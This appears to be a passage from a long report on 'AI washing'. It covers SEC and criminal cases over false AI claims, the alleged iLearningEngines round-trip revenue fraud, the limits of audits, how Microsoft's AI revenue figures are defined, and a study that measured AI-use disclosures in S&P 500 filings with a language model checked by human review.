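The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. One of them, Toronto-based Delphia, said that it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Carrier Management reports that the SEC found Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it described. The claim was false about both capability and use, and much of the proof came from Delphia itself. According to the SEC's order, the firm admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used its clients' data as advertised, or built an algorithm to do so, but it kept making similar claims. Delphia paid $225,000.

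Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, paid $175,000. It had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", which were also claims about capability and use. According to the SEC's order, the firm could not produce documents to support the first claim, and this counted against it under the Marketing Rule. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

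In June 2024 the SEC filed a contested complaint against Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, though the case is sometimes grouped with these settlements. The agency alleges that she lied about Joonko's customers and revenue as well as its technology, which she said used "seven different AI algorithms". Prosecutors charged her on the same day. Their indictment relies on an allegedly forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders. It does not identify any specific false statement about AI, as Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler point out in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. Whether a bank statement is real is easier to establish than whether a program amounts to seven AI algorithms, because the bank can confirm it.

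The case most like Nate's is that of Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In a settled order of January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had made two false or misleading claims about its product. Presto had presented the speech recognition as its own, although the units in restaurants ran another company's technology until September 2022. After switching to its own version, it said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, although most orders still needed human help. Evidence of whose software the units ran showed that the first, a capability claim about what Presto had built, was misleading, and the frequency of human help showed that the second, a use claim, was false. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

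Presto is also a real example of how much an automation rate can depend on what counts as human intervention. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that the company's website had advertised taking more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", and later changed this to "without any restaurant or staff intervention". The new wording did not rule out help from workers in the Philippines, who were helping with more than 70% of orders.

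Kubient, an advertising technology company, came closest to making a false effect claim. Its software, KAI, was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. In its share offering documents, Kubient said that KAI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. Supporting that figure would require comparing KAI's results with its rivals' on similar data, but the SEC alleged in September 2024 that Kubient had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day, though prosecutors described that case as accounting fraud.

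### Ordinary fraud, and what it leaves out

In all these cases, the authorities could point to something that did not exist or to work that people were secretly doing. None required a court to decide how much of a company's growth or savings came from AI. If Nate had automated its orders and then credited the AI with twice the savings it produced, the Slack message and the contractors would not have exposed the error.

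Quinn Emanuel regard the cases as ordinary fraud law applied to a new industry, which would mean the SEC needs no special rules for AI. They compare Nate with Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million by promising a revolutionary analyser but, according to the SEC, processed most samples on modified commercial machines. In both cases, investors allegedly believed that a new technology was producing what customers received, whether test results or trainers. The SEC's enforcement director at the time likewise called the Joonko case an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords.

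One objection is that these cases don't address ordinary exaggeration. Most companies that overstate AI's benefits do use AI, but they may never have calculated what their results would have been without it. There may then be no internal message that contradicts the chief executive, so a company that avoids measuring AI's effect is harder to prosecute than one that keeps a dashboard. The auditable records that Velikodny wants would help check claims about what AI can do and whether a company uses it, but not claims about an effect that nobody measured.

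Both views fit the record. Fraud law is meant to spare people who make honest mistakes, so the lack of cases over poor estimates is partly intended. But it isn't evidence that such estimates are rare, because authorities choose cases they expect to prove. The settlements also give little guidance on where the legal limits lie. Quinn Emanuel notes that defendants who settle do not force a court to test the SEC's theory, so it thinks a verdict in Saniger's case would matter. Even a conviction would give little guidance on exaggerated savings, though, because the dispute is over whether the technology worked at all.

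Judging by its overall totals, the SEC seems unlikely to pursue many harder cases soon. Its 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 led to orders for about $1.1 billion. WilmerHale report that 235 of them were standalone cases, mostly frauds in the sale of securities and cases against investment advisers. The previous year's orders totaled $17.9 billion, but only $2.7 billion after the SEC's own adjustments, so the underlying fall was much smaller than it looks. The agency also returned about $731 million to harmed investors, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

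These totals do not show how many cases involved AI. The choice of defendants may matter more. Two-thirds of the standalone cases charged individuals, and Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) found that the share of actions brought only against companies or other organisations fell to a record low of 22% in the first half of the year. This focus on individuals suits a case against a founder who allegedly hid a dashboard, but probably not one in which an inflated estimate of AI savings passed through several departments that each trusted the previous one.

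## iLearningEngines: an AI company accused of inventing its revenue

iLearningEngines, based in Maryland, said that it sold an AI platform for training staff and students. It reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that its founder and chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, fabricated at least 90% of that. Their indictment became public on 17 April 2026. The dispute at Nate is over whether AI did the work, but here it is over whether most of the customers were real.

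### The alleged scheme

The company described itself as a "learning as a service platform" for health care until 2020, when it began calling the platform AI-powered, according to a shareholder complaint quoted in Cole Schotz's *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake ‘Fake Revenue’ Suit*. It joined the Nasdaq in April 2024, under the ticker AILE, by merging with a listed shell company that had raised money to buy a private business. Nearly all the shell's investors took their money back instead of holding shares in the merged company, which shrank the shell's fund from $287.5 million to $5.9 million. iLearningEngines had only $800,000 in cash the month before the merger, but its market value later reached $1.5 billion.

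After listing, iLearningEngines claimed more than 1,000 business customers and 4.4 million licensed users. Many of the customers were shell companies belonging to employees, friends and relatives, according to *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), a summary of the indictment by the law firm Debevoise. Others allegedly signed fake contracts in exchange for money or the prospect of future business, CFO Dive reports. Prosecutors say the executives faked revenue through round-trip transactions, in which a company sends money to a supposed customer and gets it back as payment. The money came from investors and lenders, according to *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (Stempel, 2026).

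The collapse began in August 2024, when Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the shares and would profit if they fell, published *iLearningEngines*. The report argued that the company's revenue and expenses were largely fake. The share price more than halved. Chidambaran denied the claims at the time, according to NRI Pulse's *AI Unicorn or House of Cards?* (2026), but prosecutors allege that he and Naqvi then misled lenders and arranged further round trips. In November the company's auditor, Marcum, withdrew its opinions on past accounts, and the company disclosed an SEC subpoena, ElevenFlo reports. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy in December 2024 and went into liquidation the following March, with more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities.

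Chidambaran and Naqvi face ten counts, including securities fraud, wire fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. The enterprise count carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. No public report appears to give their pleas or a trial date. The SEC does not appear to have brought its own case.

### One round trip in numbers

Suppose a software company has $10 million in borrowed cash and no real customers. A shell company owned by the chief executive's friend signs a contract to buy $12 million of licences.

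| Step | Cash | Revenue so far | Costs so far | Customer still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company borrows money | $10m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It invoices the shell for licences | $10m | $12m | $0 | $12m |
| It pays the shell for "training data" | $0 | $12m | $10m | $12m |
| The shell pays most of the invoice | $10m | $12m | $10m | $2m |
| They repeat all this next quarter | $10m | $24m | $20m | $4m |

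After four trips, the company reports annual revenue of $48 million and a profit of $8 million. It still has, and still owes, the $10 million it borrowed. The whole profit consists of receivables, the money that customers owe, and the shell can pay only if the company sends it more cash. The profit disappears if the company records that cash as a cost, but not if it records it as the purchase of an asset, such as a dataset.

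Large receivables are therefore a warning sign, though fast-growing companies with honest customers have them too. iLearningEngines' assets were mostly receivables when it went bankrupt, according to Bondoro.

The invented purchase of data also matters because US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract payments to a customer from its revenue, unless it gets something distinct in return that is worth the price. If the data is worthless, the first trip produces at most $2 million of revenue. Hindenburg Research was suspicious of a similar arrangement at iLearningEngines, which said one unnamed customer paid it $50.3 million a year and received about $30 million a year for datasets. Money can move in a circle without fraud. For example, AI companies openly invest in customers that then buy real computing power from them.

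Most of iLearningEngines' reported business needed even less cash than the example. It ran through an unnamed "Technology Partner", which supposedly resold the platform, collected customers' payments and charged for its own services. In 2023 the partner reportedly collected $389.4 million and charged $388.2 million. The two companies offset these amounts, and the remaining $1.2 million went towards iLearningEngines' debt to the partner. Over 90% of the year's revenue therefore produced almost no cash. A genuine reseller could work this way, but an auditor would need the reseller's records to check it.

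### Tests that could expose it

Auditors usually start by writing directly to customers to confirm what they bought and how much they owe. This test fails if the customer is part of the scheme. US auditing standards warn that a third party colluding with managers may send a false confirmation, and prosecutors say the iLearningEngines executives sent one to a lender. An auditor should therefore first check that the customer exists and could afford the contract. One prospective investor looked for a customer that had supposedly agreed to pay $50 million a year and found "no trace" of it. Naqvi allegedly told a prospective investor that this customer was one of the company's three biggest.

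Ownership checks can reveal links between the company and its customers. In November 2023 the SEC asked iLearningEngines whether the Technology Partner was a related party, which broadly means that the two shared owners or that one could control or significantly influence the other. The company said it was not. Hindenburg Research matched the date of a contract mentioned in company filings with one in a bank document, and concluded that the partner was Experion, a Dubai firm. Corporate records listed two senior iLearningEngines employees as directors and shareholders of Experion's Indian affiliate. An archived web page from 2020 listed Chidambaran as Experion's American contact.

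An auditor could have made the same searches. But the SEC had found in 2023 that Marcum's background checks on new clients relied on forms the clients filled in and on cursory internet searches. That finding concerned Marcum's general practices, not its work for iLearningEngines.

Registers do not reveal every friendly customer. Manhattan prosecutors have charged two former executives of Near Intelligence, a data company, and the head of MobileFuse, a private advertising company, over another alleged round-trip scheme (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged*). MobileFuse was a real business, so checking that it existed would not have exposed the alleged scheme. Near's bankruptcy trustee is suing the company's auditor, UHY, for missing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Audit Firm UHY Sued by Near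 Intelligence Over Ex-SPAC Bankruptcy* (2025). Near's founder has a January trial date but was negotiating a plea, according to Law360's *Data Co. Founder's $25M Fraud Trial Set For January*.

Matching bank receipts to invoices would not expose a round trip either, because the customer really does pay. The auditor has to find out where the customer got the money. iLearningEngines allegedly told its auditor that it had no access to one customer's financial statements, although prosecutors say its executives directed and controlled that customer. An auditor who cannot get a customer's statements can still search the company's own bank statements for similar sums that left shortly before the payments arrived. Splitting the money between several shell companies would make those sums harder to match.

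Usage logs could show whether 4.4 million people had access to the platform and used it. The reported revenue was about $96 per licensed user. In 2022, iLearningEngines bought In2vate, a small training company that brought it more than two million users. Hindenburg Research examined In2vate's public contracts and found none that supported even $5 per user. One school district paid $2.75 per user, or about $1,278 a year in total. Private customers may have paid more, but they would have had to pay vastly more to make up the difference.

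Logs are an imperfect test of revenue, because a customer owes the licence fee even if nobody logs in. Prosecutors also allege that the executives created false signs of customer activity. A few hundred log-ins are easy to fake, but years of activity by millions of users, with matching bills from an outside cloud provider, would be harder to fake.

Hindenburg also compared the company's claims with accounts filed abroad. iLearningEngines reported $138 million of revenue from India in 2022, while its only Indian subsidiary reported about $853,000 for the year to March 2023. Indian customers could have signed with another company in the group or with the Technology Partner, so the gap alone does not prove fraud. An auditor could have asked which company the customers signed with and requested the contracts.

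### The investors' lawsuit

A federal judge in Maryland dismissed investors' suit against the executives, directors and Marcum on 20 March 2026, four weeks before the indictment became public. She ruled that the investors had assumed "without adequate explanation" that the payments were round trips. She accepted that iLearningEngines and Experion had many staff in common, but not that the investors had shown significant influence or control. She also declined to treat the Hindenburg report as a disclosure that had corrected false information, partly because Hindenburg disclaimed its accuracy.

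She also refused to let the investors demand documents early, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that represented some of the directors. The investors therefore had to explain the payments without the bank records that would show where the money went. Prosecutors can subpoena such records. Neither the dismissal nor the indictment establishes whether the revenue was genuine. These investors cannot refile their claims. Another investor, who dropped a separate suit in early April, still can, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Company Investor Drops Revenue Accounting Suit* (2026).

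### What an audit covers

A financial audit tests whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, whether from error or fraud. The auditor checks samples of transactions and gives "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. If the allegations are true, Marcum approved false revenue figures that its audit was supposed to test.

Auditors check the rest of the annual report much less closely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, covers it in a standard, AS 2710. Auditors must read the rest of the report and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts, but they do not have to find evidence for it. If Calder, the invented customs company, wrote that "AI raised our revenue by 12%", its auditor would see that revenue did rise 12% and find nothing inconsistent. The auditor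 would question a claim of 15%. If the auditor happened to know that the price rise explained a third of the growth, the standard would call for the auditor to discuss the claim with management, but the auditor has no duty to investigate what caused the growth.

Audits do not cover earnings calls. A chief executive can report an audited revenue figure and then credit AI with the increase, and listeners may not realise that the auditor checked only the figure.

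### Paying for a separate check

A company could hire an accounting firm to examine an AI claim separately, in what US professional standards call an attestation engagement. Managers would first write down the claim and the criteria for measuring it, such as which costs Calder counts as support. The criteria must be precise enough for different people to reach reasonably consistent results. "AI is transforming our support" would be too vague to meet that requirement. Debevoise advises companies to define "AI" precisely and share the definition across their engineering, legal and investor-relations teams. The definition would also give an accountant something to test the claim against.

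The accountant would then check the claim against the company's records. A full examination ends in an opinion, much like an audit. A review is cheaper but provides less assurance, because it relies mostly on questions and analysis. The company could also pay for specific checks, such as comparing 200 logged queries with staff records, and receive the findings without an overall conclusion.

Under international auditing standards, one inherent limit of an audit is the need to finish in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, but cost alone does not justify skipping a test that has no alternative. Calder's chatbot saved $90,000, and the fee for a full examination could take up a large part of that.

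The counterfactual is a more basic problem than the fee, because Calder will never observe what support would have cost without the chatbot. Auditors already assess uncertain estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, so uncertainty alone doesn't put an AI claim beyond them. But a bank can eventually compare its estimate with the loans that were repaid, and Calder can't make that comparison. An accountant could confirm that Calder used accurate records and followed its stated method, but readers would still have to judge whether that method separates AI's effect from everything else.

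### Invented test results and an imaginary waiting list

Kubient's auditors received false evidence that its AI had done the work. The advertising technology company recorded about $1.3 million of revenue in early 2020, nearly all of that quarter's total, for scanning customers' data with its fraud-detection software, but it had not run the scans. Prosecutors said that Paul Roberts, the chief executive, had staff make up reports of the results and gave them to the auditors. The SEC alleges that the finance chief and the head of the board's audit committee also misled the auditors. Watching the software run on the customers' data would have been a better test for the auditors than reading Kubient's reports.

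GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, planned a marketplace for AI products. Its alleged misstatements were about the future and demand, so an audit of past revenue would probably have missed them. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors between 2019 and 2024. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and valued itself at more than $200 million. It also advertised as many as 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleges that the marketplace was never commercially viable, the valuations were the founder's subjective estimates, the partnerships were unenforceable and the waiting list did not exist.

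GenesisAI and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations. Cheishvili agreed to pay about $109,000 including interest, roughly 2% of what the company raised. The SEC charged only negligence. That standard could also apply to managers who credit AI with a company's growth without checking, if they do so while selling the company's shares.

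## Microsoft: what is counted as AI revenue

On its earnings call of 29 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) said its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. A run rate is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. In January 2025 the figure was $13 billion. Microsoft did not say which revenue it counts as AI, which makes the figure hard for outsiders to assess. Nobody accuses Microsoft of inventing customers, as prosecutors accuse the managers of iLearningEngines of doing.

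### What the $37 billion covers

Microsoft rents computing power to companies that develop AI models, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Other businesses pay to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also sells its own AI products, such as Copilot, an assistant built into Word and Excel, and GitHub Copilot, which writes code. The figure presumably covers all of these.

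It is unclear whether Microsoft's AI total includes some kinds of revenue. On the April call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that AI applications had driven 50% growth in revenue from Cosmos DB, a database. He did not say whether any of that revenue counts as AI revenue, or whether the AI total includes the share of its own sales that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. In October 2024, as the AI business approached $10 billion, Nadella told analysts that it was "all inference", which means running finished models rather than training new ones. If that is still true, the $37 billion figure excludes the computing that OpenAI rents for training, but Nadella did not repeat the statement when he announced the figure.

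Nadella and Amy Hood, the finance chief, used different names for the measure. Nadella called it "ARR", which in software usually means annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions a company expects customers to renew. Hood called it an "annual revenue run rate", which can include revenue that may not recur. The difference matters because many Azure customers pay for the computing they use and can use less the next month.

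The two published figures are consistent with each other. Growth of 123% implies a run rate of about $16.6 billion in early 2025, one quarter after the $13 billion figure. That 28% rise in three months is in line with the 175% annual growth Microsoft reported at the time. Microsoft may therefore have used the same definition for both figures, whatever that definition is.

### A run rate is not a year's revenue

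If Microsoft calculated its annual figure by multiplying one quarter's revenue by four, its AI business took in about $9.25 billion in the three months to March 2026. Assuming steady growth of 123% a year, revenue in the three previous quarters, working backward, would have been about $7.6 billion, $6.2 billion and $5.1 billion, for a total of about $28 billion over the year. If Microsoft instead multiplied a single month's revenue by 12, the year's total was closer to $26 billion.

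A run rate can still be a fair rough guide to the coming year. It will be too low if the business keeps growing, and too high if the period it is based on included a one-off sale or if a large customer leaves.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft show how far a run rate can differ from a full year's revenue. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its financial year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. It booked $10 billion in the following quarter, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports from the company's quarterly filing. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) annualizes this to about $40 billion. That run rate is two-thirds higher than the last full year's revenue from OpenAI, and larger than the run rate Microsoft gave in April for its entire AI business.

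Microsoft's accounts have no line for AI revenue. Its auditors test the year's total revenue and how Microsoft divides it between business segments, but they do not test its AI revenue figure, which is a multiple of one quarter's sales. SEC guidance on company metrics would call for a definition if the figure appeared in management's discussion of results, but Microsoft gave it on a call.

Microsoft also chooses when to publish the number. In January 2026 it told investors only that its AI business was larger than some of its biggest franchises. It gave no AI run rate on the July call, and the October results announcement, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, did not include one either. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, noted that the company had also stopped disclosing how much AI contributes to Azure's growth. Azure's growth rose from 40% in the March quarter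 to 48% in the September quarter, so there is little sign that Microsoft was using these gaps to hide a bad quarter, as companies can.

### How much depends on OpenAI

If the AI business kept growing at the same pace until June, its revenue for the 2026 financial year was about $34 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be about 70% of that, if Microsoft counts all of it as AI revenue. Corden (2026) gives the same share in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Copilot's sales are much smaller. It had just over 20 million paid seats in April, which would bring in about $7.2 billion a year at the list price of $30 a month, before discounts.

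OpenAI looks more or less important depending on the total that someone compares it with.

| Microsoft's revenue, year to June 2026 | Amount | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $331 billion | 7% |
| Microsoft Cloud | $214 billion | up to 11% |
| Azure | $102 billion | up to 24% |
| AI business (estimate) | $34 billion | up to about 70% |

On the July call, Hood used the second row, saying that nearly 90% of cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", meaning the developers of the most advanced models. That is consistent with the other figures, but Microsoft Cloud also includes subscriptions to Word and Excel. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) points out that the 90% doesn't show how much Azure relies on OpenAI, and Microsoft has not published enough to calculate it. Analysts at the bank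 Stifel estimated that OpenAI produced about half of Azure's growth in the 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026).

The contracted backlog, which is revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet earned, shows the same dependence. It reached $625 billion at the end of 2025, and on the January call Hood put OpenAI's share at about 45%, or some $280 billion. Most of that share came from OpenAI's commitment in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The total backlog grew 110% in a year, while the part from other customers grew 28%.

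By June 2026 the backlog had grown 84% to $678 billion. Excluding OpenAI, it had grown 25%. Hood did not update OpenAI's share on the July call, but the two growth rates imply that it was still at least 31%. She also said that customers other than the frontier model companies accounted for all of the backlog's growth since March. Microsoft expected to recognize only about 30% of the backlog as revenue within a year. The rest depends on customers, including OpenAI, being able to pay well beyond that year.

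### AI inside a bundle

Companies often add AI to products that customers already buy. In early 2026 Microsoft began including Security Copilot, which it had sold separately, in E5, an existing subscription for large businesses. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), it later launched E7, which combines E5, Copilot, security software and a tool for managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Customers had bought millions of E7 seats by October. Each seat has a single price, so someone has to decide how much of it to count as AI revenue.

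Suppose a software firm has a million customers who pay $20 a month for office programs. It adds an AI assistant, which costs $10 a month on its own, and raises the subscription price to $24.

| Rule | AI revenue per customer, per month | AI revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole subscription | $24 | $288 million |
| Split it in proportion to the separate prices | $8 | $96 million |
| Count only the price rise | $4 | $48 million |

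The firm could publish any of these as its "AI revenue", and the largest is six times the smallest. The first rule counts revenue from spreadsheets as AI revenue. The second resembles how US accounting rules split a contract between separate products, but it treats customers who never open the assistant as if they had chosen to buy it. The third is the most conservative here, but it would count an ordinary price rise for inflation as AI revenue, and would count nothing if the firm added the assistant without raising the price.

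None of the rules compares the firm's revenue with what it would have been without the assistant, so none measures how much revenue the assistant added. The firm might have raised the price to $23 anyway, and the extra dollar it charged might have driven away 50,000 customers. In that case, its revenue without the assistant would have been $289.8 million, slightly more than the actual $288 million.

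In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer subscriptions and raised the US price by $3 a month, which took the Personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue from these subscriptions rose 24% while the number of subscriptions rose 7%, so revenue per subscription rose about 16%. Hood attributed part of the revenue growth to the price increase. The growth does not show that customers wanted Copilot, since many may simply have let their subscriptions renew.

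Subscribers could still pay the old price for a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had hidden this option from about 2.7 million people, and Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The share of customers who kept Copilot when they clearly saw both prices would be much better evidence of its value to them than the rise in revenue.

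### When the definition of Azure changed

In September 2026 Microsoft cut its business segments from three to two and narrowed what it counts as Azure. It moved GitHub's cloud services, other developer services and Security Copilot into the Microsoft 365 business line, and its health-care products into another line. Nadella said Azure would become "more purely our consumption-based platform and infrastructure business", The Next Web reports.

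In July Microsoft had said that Azure's revenue for the financial year passed $100 billion, up 41%. Under the new definition it was $101.9 billion, up 40% from $72.6 billion, according to eWeek. Customer spending was the same under both definitions. The growth rate changed little because Microsoft recalculated both years.

Mixing the definitions produces a larger error. Microsoft had earlier put Azure's revenue for the 2025 financial year at more than $75 billion. Comparing the new $101.9 billion figure with that one gives growth of at most 36%, which is wrong under either definition.

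Microsoft 365's commercial cloud revenue grew 14% in the June quarter under the old definition and 17% in the September quarter under the new one, which includes the products moved into that business line. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the addition of GitHub Copilot, whose sales were rising fast. An analyst should compare the September quarter only with past quarters that Microsoft has restated under the new definition.

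Under the new structure, Microsoft also reports Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, beginning with $33.2 billion for July to September, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). Investors can now check Azure's growth for themselves. But the larger of the two segments is called "Agents and Infra", so readers could easily mistake its $76.8 billion of quarterly revenue for AI revenue, although it includes a great deal of email, storage and ordinary computing.

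### Gross and net sales

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud firm rather than from the developer. Suppose a customer pays a cloud firm $100 to use a model, and the cloud firm keeps $20 and passes on $80. The developer could report gross revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or net revenue of $80. Its cash and profit are the same either way.

Under US accounting rules, a company must report the gross amount of a sale if it controls the product before the customer receives it, and the net amount if it only arranges or supplies someone else's sale. Because contracts differ and control can be hard to judge, two developers with similar sales may correctly report different revenue.

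How a company counts sales through partners can change its headline revenue considerably. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. The following month, Axios reported that it was $20 billion less. According to its sources, the higher figure had included sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts them. Comparing Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's lower one would therefore have made Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it was.

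Neither OpenAI figure came from published accounts. Companies that sell shares to the US public must explain in the notes to their audited accounts how they recognise revenue, so Anthropic's offering documents are a better source for its method than a press report about its run rate. An investor comparing the two companies should put their revenue on the same basis, or compare gross profit, which is the same whether revenue is reported gross or net.

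### Counting the same money more than once

Even when every company reports its revenue correctly, the total for the industry can be wrong. Suppose a law firm pays a software firm $100 for an AI tool that drafts contracts. The software firm pays a model developer $60 to run the tool, and the developer pays a cloud firm $40 for computing.

| Company | Reported AI revenue | Paid to the next company | Value added |
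|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud firm | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Total | $200 | $100 | $100 |

The three companies report $200 of AI revenue between them, but the law firm spent only $100. If the cloud firm also bought $25 of chips, the total would rise to $225 without anybody using more AI. To measure the size of the market, an analyst should add up either what final customers spend or each company's value added, both of which come to $100 here.

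Microsoft can appear in several rows of this table. It sells Copilot to final customers and rents computing power to OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT to final customers. Part of the money from a ChatGPT subscription can therefore appear in both companies' revenue, and adding their AI revenue would count it twice.

Payments between suppliers can also exceed what final customers spend. If the model developer pays the cloud firm $40 to train a model that it never sells, the cloud firm has still earned $40, and that money came from investors.

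### Suppliers that fund their customers

Microsoft funds some of the AI companies that buy its computing. It has promised OpenAI $13 billion in funding and owns about 27% of the company. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Azure runs partly on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money may return to Nvidia through Anthropic and then Microsoft.

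Critics call such deals circular and worry that they make demand look stronger than it is. A supplier that pays for its customers' orders can report growth as long as it keeps paying, and its rising share price may help it raise more money. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers lent money to new network companies that bought from them. When many of those customers failed, the suppliers lost the loans and the sales.

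The usual reply is that financing a customer is an old and legitimate practice. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines buy planes. In a sham round trip, such as the one alleged at iLearningEngines, the customer doesn't want the product, which may not even exist. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic use the computing they buy to serve real customers, and Microsoft discloses its stake in OpenAI and the revenue it earns there.

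The amounts also show that Microsoft is not just getting its own money back from OpenAI. Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion of its promised funding by December 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and $11.9 billion by the following June, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. So it added about $200 million in half a year, and the total it has paid in is about half of the $24.1 billion it booked from OpenAI in the 2026 financial year alone.

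But OpenAI also relies on other investors, some of which are suppliers too. If these investors stopped funding it before its own sales covered its costs, Microsoft could lose revenue even though every past sale was genuine. Disclosure lets investors see this risk but does not reduce it. Nadella seems wary of customer concentration. Millward reports that on the October call he was dismissive of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". OpenAI alone provided about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter.

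Unpaid bills would be one early sign of trouble. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026 and $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO. The September debt equals a little over two months of sales at that quarter's pace, which is not alarming for a large business customer, and sales were growing too.

Funding circles can affect profit as well as revenue. In the June quarter, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic. Its adjusted earnings included this gain, although they exclude the effect of its investment in OpenAI. An investor who used adjusted earnings to judge how well Microsoft's products were selling would have had to subtract the gain.

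An analyst would need OpenAI's accounts as well as Microsoft's to find out how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from final demand. The analyst could then compare what OpenAI collects from its customers with what it pays for computing each quarter. If customers' payments cover a growing share of the computing bill, it matters less who provided the early funding.

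## S&P 500 filings and earnings calls: how much describes AI in use

Microsoft is unusual in selling AI at scale. Most big companies buy or build AI for their own work, and investors learn about that use mainly from filings and earnings calls. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, these companies have reported AI use much more often. Their other statements about AI have increased faster, and very few companies give a figure for AI's effect on their profits.

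### What counts as a report of use

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, collected 33,064 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at any point in those years. The filings are annual, quarterly and current reports. Current reports announce events such as new earnings. A keyword search of about 22.9 million sentences found 26,279 passages about AI, each made up of a sentence with an AI term and the sentences on either side.

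Karasan counts a passage as operational disclosure if it states that the company itself now uses a named kind of AI for a named purpose. Sentences from Calder, the invented customs company, show what qualifies and what does not.

| Sentence in Calder's annual report | Operational? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our clerks use machine learning to read invoices" | Yes | Calder uses a named technology for a named task |
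| "We plan to use machine learning to answer queries" | No | A plan |
| "We are testing a chatbot with ten customers" | No | A pilot |
| "Rivals' use of AI could reduce demand for our services" | No | Somebody else's use |
| "AI is transforming world trade" | No | No user and no task |

In operational disclosures, therefore, companies mostly claim to be using AI. Karasan did not check whether these claims were true, and they need not mention any effect on costs or revenue.

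Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, classified each passage three times. Karasan accepted the label "operational" only if at least two results agreed and pointed to overlapping words in the passage.

### Correcting the model's mistakes

A human annotator then classified 1,000 of the passages. Karasan had decided in advance to use the model's labels uncorrected only if at least 85% of the passages it called operational really were. The figure was 80.6%. The model also found only 56.6% of the passages that were truly operational, so Karasan used the audit to correct its count:

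p = [ΣM + Σ₁(H − M) + Σ₂(H − M)/π] / N

Here p is the operational share and N is the number of passages. M is the model's label and H is the human's, each 1 for operational and 0 for anything else. ΣM is the number of passages the model labels operational. Σ₁ adds up the corrections from a first batch of audited passages, and Σ₂ does the same for a later random sample. π is the chance that the sample includes a given passage. Dividing by π weights each correction in the sample to account for similar passages that nobody read, so if the annotator reads one in ten, each correction counts ten times.

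Suppose the model labels 90 of 1,000 passages operational. The annotator starts with 20 passages, ten with each label, chosen to include likely mistakes. That leaves 80 passages labelled operational and 900 labelled not operational. The annotator then reads a random 40 of the 80 and a random 90 of the 900.

| Part of the formula | What the annotator finds | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's count | | 90 |
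| First batch | 3 operational passages missed, 1 wrongly included | +2 |
| Random sample, labelled operational | 8 wrongly included, each standing for 2 | −16 |
| Random sample, labelled not operational | 6 missed, each standing for 10 | +60 |
| Corrected count | | 136 |

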